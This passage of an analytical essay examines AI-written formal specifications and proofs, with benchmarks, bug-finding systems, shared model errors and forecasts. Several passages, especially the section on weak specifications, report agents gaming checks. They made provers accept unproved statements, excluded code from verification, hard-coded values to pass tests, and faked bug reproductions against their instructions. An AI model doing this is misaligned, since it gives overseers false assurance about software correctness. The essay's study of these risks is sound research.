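`new_pc` is the next address, `sext_from` turns the field into a signed number, and `jalr_target` clears the last bit. Because the theorem uses the same helper functions as the code, proving it cannot reveal a mistake in them. If `sext_from` treated the field as unsigned, a jump from 1,000 with offset −4 would go to 5,092 instead of 996, and the theorem would still hold. A separate theorem requires the last bit of the new address to be 0, but 5,092 satisfies that too. The proofs would miss the mistake unless another theorem specified what `sext_from` should return.

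Fang and Xiong report no such fault, and a simple test would probably catch it. But a language model also wrote the 265 tests, and a model that misreads the processor manual may repeat the mistake in the specification, the code and the expected test results. The fuzzing could not have helped, because a jump to the wrong address does not necessarily cause a crash. Testing the interpreter against a real processor or an independent simulator would provide much stronger evidence.

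In the project on checking solvers, Philipp kept a person in charge of the specifications, but no human read the code or proofs. Once a person and several reviewing agents had approved a specification, a tool stopped the agents who wrote the code from changing it. Philipp states that this only protects a specification from tampering and that people can still approve a wrong one. When the team planted faults to test the process, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the process failed in six places, which the team then repaired.

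One of the team's own checkers had an incomplete specification. The checker ends by calling either a function that prints "verified" or one that reports a rejection. As a negative test, the team swapped the two calls. The checker still passed verification, although it now printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected, because the proof covered its decision but not the message shown to users. In the revised version, the checker can print "verified" only where the prover has established that the claim is true.

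Human review can also miss specification bugs. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software projects, reports a contradiction between two specifications that manual review missed and an agent later exposed. Human control over the specification is still useful when agents verify code they did not write. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents proved 22 theorems about existing C code, but only people could approve changes to the specifications. The work exposed undefined behaviour in one path through the decoder. An agent free to edit the specification could have made the proof pass by adding a precondition that excluded this path.

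Another approach is to use an existing program as the specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that translate C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean and compare each translation with the original. For smaller functions that already exist in Lean, the agents write a faster version and prove that it gives the same result on every valid input. This is stricter than requiring a round trip, because a function that merely copies its input fails if the original compresses data in the zlib format. But the faster version must also reproduce any bug in the original.

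## Measurements of specifications written by language models

lean-zip, the Ada/SPARK software and the other programs built by agents show how model-written specifications can go wrong, but not how often. To measure that, researchers give models a fixed set of problems described in English, collect the specifications they write and count the good ones. The counting is difficult because no proof checker can compare a formal specification with an English description.

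### Four ways to misspecify a search

*Verus-SpecGym* illustrates the possible faults with a search problem. The input is a sorted list and a number k. The output is the first position at which k occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if it does not occur. Each of these specifications gives the wrong verdict on a simple test:

| Fault | Test that exposes it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition forbids repeated numbers | It rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Incomplete |
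| The precondition doesn't require a sorted list | It accepts [3, 2, 3] | Wrong |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | It rejects −1 when k is 24 and the list does not contain 24 | Wrong |
| The postcondition allows any position of k | It accepts position 3 for k = 20, although the first 20 is at position 1 | Incomplete |

The second specification is wrong because a correct binary search, which relies on the order of the list, would fail verification.

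Benchmark papers usually call a postcondition sound if it allows only correct results and complete if it allows all correct results. *Beyond Postconditions* uses the two terms the other way around. The benchmark papers' definitions for preconditions also differ from one another.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave models 189 short programming problems in Lean. Each problem came with a reference specification that people had written or checked. A prover first tried to show that the model's specification agreed with the reference. If the prover reached no answer, the system used test cases instead, typically five valid and twelve invalid.

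*CLEVER* (2025) adapts 161 problems from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and sets a stricter standard by requiring the model to prove in Lean that its specification is equivalent to a human-written reference that it did not see while writing. The vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues (2025) supplies the specifications and tests only code and proofs, as Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) point out in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, so it has no score for specifications.

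*Verus-SpecGym* tests specifications by running them, so it needs no reference specifications. It extends Verus so that a specification can run like a program, and covers 581 problems from the contest website Codeforces. It runs each specification on its problem's official tests, supplemented with "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break other people's solutions. A specification passes only if it gives the right verdict on every test.

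| Benchmark | Model | Specifications | Code and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | o3 (2025) | 52.3% | Code 72.6%, proofs 4.9% |
| CLEVER | Best results in 2025 | 1.9% | Code with a proof 8.7% |
| CLEVER | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 36.6% | Code with a proof 64.6% |
| *Verus-SpecGym* | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 77.8% | Not tested |
| *Verus-SpecGym* | Other leading models (2026) | 51.1–57.8% | Not tested |
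| *Verus-SpecGym* | Open models (2026) | 21.5–25.5% | Not tested |

The 2025 scores are out of date. On CLEVER, the number of accepted specifications rose from 3 to 59 in about a year, although Sosso and colleagues also used different tools and time limits. Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. A model fails on CLEVER if it writes a good specification but cannot prove it equivalent to the reference specification, or if the reference itself is wrong.

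Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 77.8 percent is probably too high. Scores in *Verus-SpecGym* fell steadily as the developers added tests, and the hacks exposed faults that the official tests had missed. A language model asked to judge the specifications missed 26 percent of the failures that the tests caught. Models also failed to specify many problems for which they could write correct code.

Sosso and colleagues tried to find out why models failed on CLEVER. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not prove the equivalence had to say whether its own specification was faulty, the reference was faulty, or the English description allowed both. About half of the references turned out to be faulty. On the 80 problems with sound ones, the agents did as follows when they also had examples, tests and some writing guidelines:

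| Model | Proved equivalent to the reference | Judged valid by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 (70%) | 76 (95%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 55 (69%) | 67 (84%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 (51%) | 57 (71%) |

Opus 4.6 therefore probably wrote good specifications for between 70 and 95 percent of these problems. Machine-checked proofs support the lower figure. The higher one depends on Opus 4.6's own judgement, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its reasoning and found it reliable.

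Ambiguous descriptions explain much of the gap. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the description doesn't mention empty lists. One specification may exclude them, and another may require the answer 0. Both are defensible, but they are not equivalent. About half of the differences that Sosso and colleagues classified were about which inputs are valid. They also asked Opus 4.6 to write a specification for every reasonable reading of 105 problems. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote matched the reference.

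In its first run, Opus 4.6 reported that its own specification was at fault in 10 of the 161 problems. With guidance, it reported this in only 2. Most of its mistakes were missing constraints, which make a specification incomplete.

In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with four set-ups. Lean accepted its specifications as well-formed for 85 to 96 percent of the VERINA problems and 69 to 90 percent of the CLEVER problems. These rates are weak evidence that the specifications are right, because a well-formed specification can still require the wrong thing.

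Nair and colleagues also constructed a specification with a postcondition that passed every test and a precondition that accepted none of the inputs the program had to handle. If a precondition accepts no input, every program meets the specification. The example shows why a benchmark has to test preconditions separately. It is not evidence that models make this mistake, because Nair and colleagues built it to test their measurements.

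### Errors in the references

The references are the closest thing to a human baseline, because people had to specify the same problems. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that automatically checking them against the benchmarks' own test cases exposed 18 faults among CLEVER's 161 references and 13 among VERINA's 189. An automatic prover raised the VERINA count to 16. The benchmarks' developers acknowledged all 18 faults for CLEVER and 15 of the 16 for VERINA. According to Sosso and colleagues, 16 of the 18 CLEVER faults were postconditions that required too little. *WybeCoder* (2026) also had to correct several CLEVER specifications, including some that no program could satisfy, when translating the benchmark for its own system.

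Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of CLEVER's 161 references faulty, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. A more thorough search thus raised the measured fault rate for these specifications from 11 to 50 percent, so VERINA's 8.5 percent should count as a minimum.

Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contained slips in the use of Lean. The most common, in 15 problems, was an "and" where the author needed an "if". Suppose a function must return 0 for negative inputs:

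```
intended:  x < 0 → result = 0
written:   x < 0 ∧ result = 0
```

The second line also requires x to be negative, so the specification wrongly rejects every result when x is 5. Another 12 problems had precedence errors, where Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently than the author intended. In 21 problems, the author misread the English description.

Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. On 34 of these problems, Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. GPT-5.4 did so on 33 and Kimi K2.5 on 24. The agents succeeded more often when the fault had weakened the specification, as one would expect from IronFleet's missing requirement.

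CLEVER's equivalence test can also accept two impossible specifications. For specifications P and Q, it asks for a proof that, for every program f,

(f satisfies P on every input) if and only if (f satisfies Q on every input)

If no program satisfies either specification, both sides of the equivalence are false for every f, so the statement holds even if P and Q have nothing else in common. Opus 4.6 proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring an example program that satisfies each.

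Opus 4.6 judged between 91 and 98 percent of its own specifications for the 161 problems valid, while about half of the human ones were faulty. The comparison favors the model, because CLEVER's developers confirmed the faults in the human specifications but nobody outside the study checked the model's. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the best models of early 2026 specified these short problems at least as well as CLEVER did. The gap is weaker evidence about people who specify kernels professionally, because so many of the human faults were slips in Lean notation.

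Careful review removes many faults before release. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 contest problems for Verus, reports that 132 specifications, or 13.1 percent, were corrected during validation. At least 73 of the corrections concerned incomplete postconditions. Two experts separately reviewed 152 postconditions that could not be tested by running them, and at first disagreed on 21.

### FM-Agent and specifications in English

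Two systems from 2026 use model-written specifications to look for bugs in whole programs, not to prove that the programs have none. When the code and specification disagree, one of them is wrong, so a faulty specification can produce a false alarm.

In *FM-AGENT*, Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a precondition and a postcondition in English for each function in a program. The same model then reasoned through the code in small blocks to check whether the postcondition followed. They applied this method to four systems written by coding agents, totaling 277,000 lines of code, and found 522 new bugs in about two days.

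The largest system was CCC, a C compiler that Anthropic built with Claude. One of its functions checks whether a word is a C keyword and immediately rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters. Those characters don't include n, so the function rejects the keyword `nullptr`. When Claude wrote a specification from this function alone, it repeated the mistake by requiring the function to reject any word that doesn't start with one of those characters. FM-Agent also draws on background material, such as the C standard, and on how the rest of the compiler uses the function. Its specification required the function to recognise the keywords of every C standard up to C23, which exposed the bug.

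FM-Agent found 339 bugs in CCC, while a version that wrote specifications from the implementation alone found 57. That version also asked the model directly whether the code met its specification, instead of reasoning through the code in small blocks, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from better specifications.

If several parts of a program call the same function, FM-Agent merges what they expect. For two callers, the rule is

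```
precondition:   P1 or P2
postcondition:  Q1 and Q2
```

Taken literally, the merged postcondition can be impossible to satisfy. For example, if one caller passes positive numbers to a function that doubles them and expects a positive result, and another passes negative numbers and expects a negative result, the merged postcondition requires a result that is both positive and negative. The language model that does the merging may detect such conflicts, but Ding and colleagues describe no separate check on the specification it produces.

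To guard against false alarms, FM-Agent then tries up to ten times to write a test that triggers each suspected bug, and reports only the bugs it can trigger. It compares CCC's results with GCC's, and a database's results with those of an established database program. Where no such program exists, it compares the result with the specification, so a wrong specification could lead it to report correct behaviour as a confirmed bug. Ding and colleagues do not count how many of the suspected bugs came from wrong specifications.

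### Specula and its repairs

In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) checked formal specifications against running code. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a program and describe its behaviour in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent and distributed systems. They also write invariants, conditions that must hold in every state the program can reach. A model checker then searches for a series of steps that breaks an invariant.

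Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, including MongoDB and a library that comes with the compiler GCC. Of these bugs, 207 were new. Cheng and colleagues reported 89, and developers had confirmed 68 by the time of publication.

Specula checks a TLA+ specification in three ways. It records real runs of the program and tests whether the specification allows them. It runs the model checker, which can reveal that the specification allows too much. Finally, it tries to make the real program go through the steps that broke an invariant.

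The second check is necessary because agents tend to fit the description to the recorded runs. In the database Kudu, servers keep copies of a log. An agent changed the description so that a server overwrote the end of its log whenever new entries arrived. This matched the recording but allowed a delayed message to delete entries that the system had already committed. The model checker found the problem, and the agent corrected the description so that a server overwrites entries only if they conflict with the new ones.

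Mistakes like this were common. Agents had to repair the description in all 48 systems and the invariants in 36. Of the violations that reached the final check, 47.5 percent were real bugs and 48.8 percent were false alarms, which the agents used to correct the description or the invariants. One invariant for a network operating system was that two gateways are never both on standby. It took four revisions because the model checker kept finding legitimate exceptions, such as when one gateway hands over to the other.

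Without these checks, some false alarms would have reached users. On five of the systems, Opus 4.8 working alone reported two real bugs and five false ones. With standard TLA+ tools, it reported three real bugs and two false ones. All seven false alarms came from wrong specifications of one security library. In one case, the agent assumed that the library verified a certificate at a point where the protocol did not guarantee this. Specula found 62 bugs in the same five systems and, according to Cheng and colleagues, reported no false ones.

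The claim of no false alarms depends on the invariants being right, because reproducing a violation shows that the program breaks the invariant but not that this is a bug. MongoDB, for example, can be set to report data as committed once most servers hold it in memory, before they write it to disk. This breaks a standard invariant, but MongoDB's developers chose it for speed. Specula's agents learned of the choice from the revision history and weakened the invariant. If they had missed it, they could have reported intended behavior as a reproduced bug. If an agent instead mistakes a bug for a design decision, it will weaken the invariant and never report the bug.

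The final check also depends on the agent following its instructions. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs. The final check also received 39 false bug reports, and the agent correctly dropped 33 of them. It "reproduced" the other six by putting the program directly into an illegal state, which the instructions forbade. Opus 4.8 did not do this.

False alarms come from invariants that are too strict, or from descriptions that allow steps the real program cannot take. In another of the seven, the description let a message arrive after a client had unsubscribed, which the code prevents. But an invariant that an agent leaves out produces no alarm, so the results for FM-Agent and Specula do not measure how many of their specifications were incomplete.

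### What short problems leave out

Half of VERINA's reference specifications have four lines or fewer, whereas seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that VERINA's problems do not fully represent real verification projects. A program that searches a list doesn't use a network, a disk or other threads, so its specification needs no model of the environment. The specification therefore can't contain errors like those in QBFT's model of hostile computers or CompCert's description of PowerPC instructions.

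The problems also come with unusually good descriptions, of a kind that kernel developers don't get. Codeforces gives exact limits on the input, and Ye and colleagues rewrote vague descriptions before testing any model.

A model that scores well on single functions can also be unlikely to specify a whole large program correctly. If it specified each function correctly 95 percent of the time and its mistakes were independent, its chance of correctly specifying all the functions in a 100-function program would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Real mistakes may cluster, so the actual chance could be higher.

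Cheng and colleagues made a rare measurement on larger systems by scoring the TLA+ descriptions of five of them with an existing benchmark. Opus 4.8 alone scored 70 percent for agreement with the code and 84 percent for satisfying a set of invariants. With Specula's checks, it scored 100 percent on both. Cheng and colleagues wrote the invariants themselves, so the scores measure how well agents describe what a program does, not how well they decide what it should do.

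## What the human record predicts for specifications written at scale

Nobody has measured how often language models misspecify whole systems. A forecast therefore has to start from the specifications that people wrote and ask what changes when models write far more of them. The case for expecting trouble has four premises:

1. As proofs get cheaper, a larger share of the remaining faults will lie in specifications and at the verification boundary.
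2. A proved component fails only if an error in the code meets an error in the specification that lets it through, and such matches are more likely when one model writes both.
3. People relied on experts who read a short specification many times, and there are too few experts to do this at the rate models write.
4. People seldom gained anything from a weak specification, but a model that has to complete a proof can.

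### Where faults remain when proofs are cheap

Proofs have been too much work for most software. In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) calculates that verifying seL4 took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of C. He can imagine models writing proofs without expert guidance within a few years, which would make verification mainstream and move the difficulty to the specification. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, likewise expects specification to become the core of engineering. Max Tegmark describes a division of labour that fits both forecasts in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, where a person writes the formal specification and a model writes the code and the proof.

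Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 faults, with 70 in the code, 20 in the shim and 10 in the specification. If proofs remove 65 of the code faults, 35 faults remain, and 30 of them are in the shim or the specification. The share of faults in those two places has risen from 30 to 86 percent, although their number hasn't changed.

If proofs took little effort to produce, those 30 might fall as well. Trying to prove the seL4 kernel correct exposed limits missing from its specifications, and CompCert's developers extended their proofs to parts of the compiler where testers had found bugs. This is a good reason to expect better software, but it doesn't refute the premise. A failed proof mainly exposes specifications that are too strong, whereas an incomplete specification makes the proof easier. Extending the proofs also moves the boundary of what is verified but doesn't remove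 it, since the code eventually interacts with hardware or a user.

Kleppmann argues that for most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. If proofs become cheaper than the bugs they prevent, developers will also verify many ordinary business programs that have no published standard or test vectors. The specifications for these programs may well be worse than those for cryptographic libraries.

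### Two errors that have to match

A prover rejects wrong code unless the specification allows what the code does wrong. If the prover works and the surroundings behave as assumed, then

```
P(component fails) = P(code wrong) × P(specification accepts it | code wrong)
```

The bar means "given that", so the second factor is the share of wrong programs that their specifications would accept. This can differ greatly from the share of all specifications that are faulty.

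To see why, take 1,000 components, of which 100 have wrong code and 50 have faulty specifications. These numbers are also invented. For simplicity, assume that a faulty specification accepts the wrong code it is paired with and a good one rejects it. If different authors write the code and the specification and their errors are independent, 5 percent of the wrong programs will have a faulty specification. If one model writes both, it may misread a requirement once and repeat the misreading. The agent that put two bits into every number in FrodoKEM would probably have required two bits in a postcondition too. Suppose this happens often enough that 35 of the faulty specifications belong to wrong programs:

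| | Independent authors | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty specifications | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong programs with a faulty specification | 5 | 35 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted | 5% | 35% |
| Components that fail | 0.5% | 3.5% |

The model is no worse than the independent authors at either task, but seven times as many components fail.

A specification and code written independently may not stay independent. When correct code doesn't meet a wrong specification, the proof fails and someone has to decide which to change. An agent told to make the proof pass may change the code to match the wrong specification. In HACL*, correcting two wrong specifications also required correcting the code.

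As long as developers keep their other checks, adding proofs cannot raise the failure rate, because the product never exceeds its first factor. Even with one model writing everything, the rate is 3.5 percent, compared with 10 percent without proofs. But Kleppmann looks forward to a time when nobody needs to read AI-generated code, just as few people read a compiler's output, and people who stop reading or testing the code may lose some of the proof's benefit.

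### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The classic evidence on shared errors concerns N-version programming, in which several programs written separately from one specification run on the same input and vote on the answer. This works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do by having 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its results with a reference program's.

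Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs, according to a calculation from the paper's statistics. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those.

One shared error was in a test of whether three points lie on a line. Some students measured the angle at one of the points and accepted only 0 degrees, but the angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two. Knight and Leveson thought the students had misunderstood the geometry. They did not blame the requirements document, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Someone who forgets the 180-degree case in the code could easily forget it in a postcondition too.

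Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper limited its conclusion to the one program it studied and left open whether voting could still be useful.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. The count within each language was 419, so programs in different languages probably failed together on mostly the same inputs.

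The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through all three. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program that uses the larger circle wrongly reports that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

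Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all individual failures, and voting usually overruled it. Voting mostly removed individual errors and left the shared one. The groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the 419 that several programs in every language got wrong.

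### Shared errors among language models

Other measurements also show that using several models helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 mostly small or older models on 224 contest problems. Voting achieved 43 or 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt barely changed how often the programs failed together.

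Failures coincided more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is worrying because specifications of the same problem often disagree about which inputs are valid.

Models also share wrong answers outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often, even when different companies had built them. Those models are now old, but if the pattern continues, better models will reduce the first factor in the formula while raising the second, so failures will decline more slowly than code errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1 and several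 Claude models shared confident errors, but it compared them on only 46 questions.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) comes closest to measuring the second factor. Three models received a requirement and code that violated it, and had to write a specification. A faithful specification would have made verification fail. Only a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax were faithful, which is about a quarter of all attempts. More capable models wrote valid syntax more often but did not improve as much in faithfulness.

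The share of valid specifications that would have let the wrong code through may be below half, because some of the unfaithful ones were wrong in other ways and the checker could not settle others. Showing a model faulty code before it writes the specification is also a harsh test, and a project can avoid it by having the model write the specification first. Still, the 35 percent in the invented example is not obviously too high.

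### How much reviewers would have to read

IronFleet's developers could ask experts to inspect 85 lines of specification. Larger projects had longer specifications, but one person could still read the whole specification. The table below assumes that a careful reader covers 100 lines an hour. The last two rows multiply the sizes of real systems that de Moura mentions by seL4's ratio of specification to code, about 0.56.

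| Software | Code (lines) | Specification (lines) | One reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, early version | 6,000 | 4,000 | 40 hours |
| seL4 in 2009 | 8,700 | 4,900 | 49 hours |
| A C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents | 100,000 | 56,000 (estimate) | 560 hours |
| COBOL code that Amazon modernised for Toyota with AI | 40 million | 22.5 million (estimate) | 225,000 hours |

Anthropic's agents wrote the compiler in two weeks. Seven people working full time would need the same two weeks to read the estimated specification once. For the COBOL code, one reading would take about 125 person-years.

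The reading speed is a guess, but it can be checked against Knight and Leveson's experiment. The students spent an average of 5.4 hours reading the requirements for a program that took them between 327 and 1,004 lines to write. That is at least 5.4 hours per thousand lines of code, and the table's estimates come to 5.6. The check is rough because the students were reading English, and they were reading to write a program rather than to find faults.

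A more serious objection is that specifications need not grow in proportion to the code. Most of a compiler's specification defines the languages it translates, so 4,000 lines might be enough for a compiler of any size. For the COBOL code, the developers could prove that the new program behaves like the old one. In both cases, the burden could be a small fraction of the estimate.

The objection is much weaker for a new program with many functions of its own, such as a hospital's booking system. Someone has to decide what each function should do, and a shorter description would leave out some of those decisions. Even at a tenth of seL4's ratio, reading the specifications for 40 million lines of such code once would take over 12 person-years. One reading is also not enough, since two teams reviewed the specification of the helicopter system SHOLIS and still missed at least 50 faults. It therefore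 looks feasible to review a single library, but not everything that models could write in a year.

### When the author gains from a weak specification

The people who verified IronFleet, CompCert and seL4 wanted systems that worked, so gaps in their specifications were mistakes that did not benefit them. An agent whose task is to complete a proof can benefit from a gap, because a weaker statement is easier to prove.

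In Philipp's project, agents made the prover accept statements without proof, and later excluded code from verification. An unproved assumption weakens the guarantee much as an overly strict precondition does. Philipp notes that AlphaVerus, an earlier system for generating verified Rust, needed a filter against the same behaviour. De Moura reports that the C compiler built by Anthropic's agents contains fixed values that serve only to pass its tests. In the Specula project, an agent changed its description of a database to match recorded runs, and the new description allowed committed data to be lost.

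These cases show that agents exploit weak checks, but not how often. In the clearest ones, agents evade a proof or a test. There is no controlled count of how often models drop a clause from a postcondition to make a proof succeed.

Weakened specifications can be overrepresented among successful proofs even if the agent has no intention to cheat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 attempts at a hard proof and 10 of them happen to weaken the specification. If 20 percent of the 90 faithful attempts succeed and 90 percent of the weakened ones do, the result is 18 proofs of the faithful specification and 9 of weakened ones. The weakened specifications then account for a third of the successes, though they were only a tenth of the attempts. Training a model on its successful proofs could strengthen the effect, because the model would also learn from the proofs of weakened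 specifications.

Organisations can have similar incentives. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that when a proof fails shortly before a release, developers may weaken the specification until the proof passes and call this engineering judgement. This is plausible, but Sistany offers no data on how often it happens. The libcrux settings that skipped slow proofs also show that human projects sometimes claim more than they have proved. The human record therefore includes some of this pressure, but people can make only so many attempts, and most of the audits covered researchers' own systems, where the pressure was probably low. The record may understate the risk from agents that retry thousands of times.

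De Moura writes that "A proof cannot be gamed" because it covers every input. This holds only while the statement being proved stays the same, which projects can ensure by preventing agents from changing an approved specification. Sistany recommends reviewing every specification change as a security matter. Neither measure helps if the approved specification was already too weak, and both depend on reviewers, whose time is scarce.

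### Second specifications

Some of the remedies now take much less work, which the premises leave out. Writing a second specification used to double a laborious part of the project. A model can now write one in minutes, and a prover can often compare the two on every possible input. A person then only has to review the differences.

Writing more than one specification for the same program is an old idea. Knight and Leveson mention a project in which developers wrote two formal specifications and compared them before anyone wrote the program. They also describe a project in which one person wrote three specifications in different languages, and they call the independence of these specifications "syntactic only".

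*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested whether two languages designed to differ from each other make a model's errors less alike. It compared pairs of wrong specifications and counted how often both had the same wrong meaning:

| Problem set | Both in one language | One in each language |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.1% | 5.7% |

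The choice of languages helped only a little on the first set. More encouragingly, most pairs of wrong specifications disagreed even when both were in the same language. Comparing them would have exposed 75 to 90 percent of these double errors with one language and 78 to 94 percent with two. If only one specification is wrong, a complete comparison always exposes the difference.

This is much better than the results for voting, probably because a vote has to produce the right answer, while a comparison only has to alert a person to a possible error. A vote among three programs fails if two share an error, but one differing specification is enough to prompt a check.

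The drawback is false alarms, since an ambiguous description allows several reasonable specifications. Someone still has to decide which reading is right, but answering a question about one unclear case is easier than deciding whether to approve 5,000 lines. Kleppmann expects language models to help translate between English and formal language, and calls the loss of subtleties in translation "a manageable risk". The comparison results support him for short problems, but nobody has reported similar figures for formal models of networks, disks or attackers.

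### Tests, shared specifications and auditing agents

Running the software can reveal faults in shims and runtimes without a better specification. A 2026 post by TW Lim, Marco Primi and Rohan Padhye of Antithesis, a company that sells automated testing, describes how little effort this can take. They tested several implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses to keep servers in agreement. Raft has a machine-checked proof, but these implementations do not.

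The test ran three servers in a simulator that disrupted the network. Each server combined the commands it had applied into a single number, called a hash, and the hashes had to match if all the servers had applied the same commands in the same order. This simple check exposed bugs in every implementation tested. In one logged run, a server applied a different 244th command from the other two. The most serious bug in HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used infrastructure tools rely on, can make servers disagree in this way. To save time, the program handled one type of message separately from its main sequence of steps, although the Raft paper assumes that steps never overlap.

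The company profits from such findings, but it published its bug report and the test, so others can check them. The company estimates that a junior engineer could write the test in less than a day, and a model could do it for very little money. Developers of verified systems could run similar tests on the unverified parts with every release. The test works without a detailed specification because it relies only on the rule that servers with the same history must match, but many programs have no such simple rule.

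Sharing specifications would ease the shortage of readers. If 50 programs use one 5,000-line specification that takes 50 hours to read, that is one hour per program, so having many experts read it becomes reasonable. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications together with the English text and the test vectors. A full proof against such a specification would have exposed the errors in FrodoKEM and SSH. A mistake in a shared specification would affect all 50 programs, but more people would be looking for it.

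De Moura suggests another way to keep specifications short, by using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. To specify a fast search for the first position of a number in a sorted list, one can write a loop that checks each position in turn and returns the first one that matches, or −1 if none does. Most programmers can check such a loop, and a specification written this way can't omit the −1 case or allow a later position. The method doesn't suit properties such as confidentiality, which concern what an attacker can learn across several runs.

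Agents can also check other agents' work. The audit by Sosso and colleagues is the best evidence that this can succeed, because the developers of the CLEVER benchmark accepted every fault the agents reported. People had to judge the findings but not search for them. Independent checking also works for the software that checks proofs. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independently written proof checkers for Lean, and any disagreement between them reveals a bug in at least one.

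However, an auditing agent may share the author's misconceptions. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. De Moura argues that the verification tools should come from a different supplier than the AI. The measurements support a similar rule for auditors, although using a different supplier reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

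An auditor is more reliable when it has independent information, such as official test vectors, an older program to compare results with, or the published standard. The optimistic case is therefore strong for compression, cryptography and compilers, but weaker for new applications, where the only other source may be the same short description that the author misread.

### Predictions

The published forecasts are hard to score because they lack specific dates. Kleppmann expects verification to become mainstream "in the foreseeable future", and de Moura is certain that developers will rebuild critical software with proofs but doesn't say when. The argument here supports narrower predictions that people could check by the end of 2028. Their thresholds are judgements based on the evidence above.

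1. **Location of faults.** Take the first independent audit that confirms at least 20 faults in AI-written verified software and examines the specification, unverified code and tools as well as the proved code. No more than one of every 20 faults will be proved code violating its own specification. A higher share would count against the first premise.
2. **Type of specification fault.** Among confirmed faults in specifications that models wrote and for which a proof succeeded, at least two-thirds will be incomplete specifications, not wrong ones. Successful proofs filter out many specifications that demand too much.
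3. **Shared errors.** Suppose researchers have a model write programs and specifications for at least 500 problems, and then have an equally capable model from another company write specifications for the same problems. The first model's specifications will accept more of its own wrong programs than the second model's will, but less than twice as many. If there is no difference, the worry about one model writing both is misplaced. If the ratio is above two, changing suppliers helps more than the current measurements suggest.
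4. **Locked specifications.** In a controlled comparison on hard problems, agents that may edit the specification will complete more proofs than agents that may not. Their final specifications will fail independent tests at least twice as often.
5. **Second specifications.** On short problems, comparing two model-written specifications will expose at least 70 percent of the faulty ones. More than half of the disagreements will come from readings that are both defensible, so people will spend most of their time clarifying requirements.

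The third and fourth experiments need only existing models, an automatic prover and a good set of hidden tests, so researchers could run them now.
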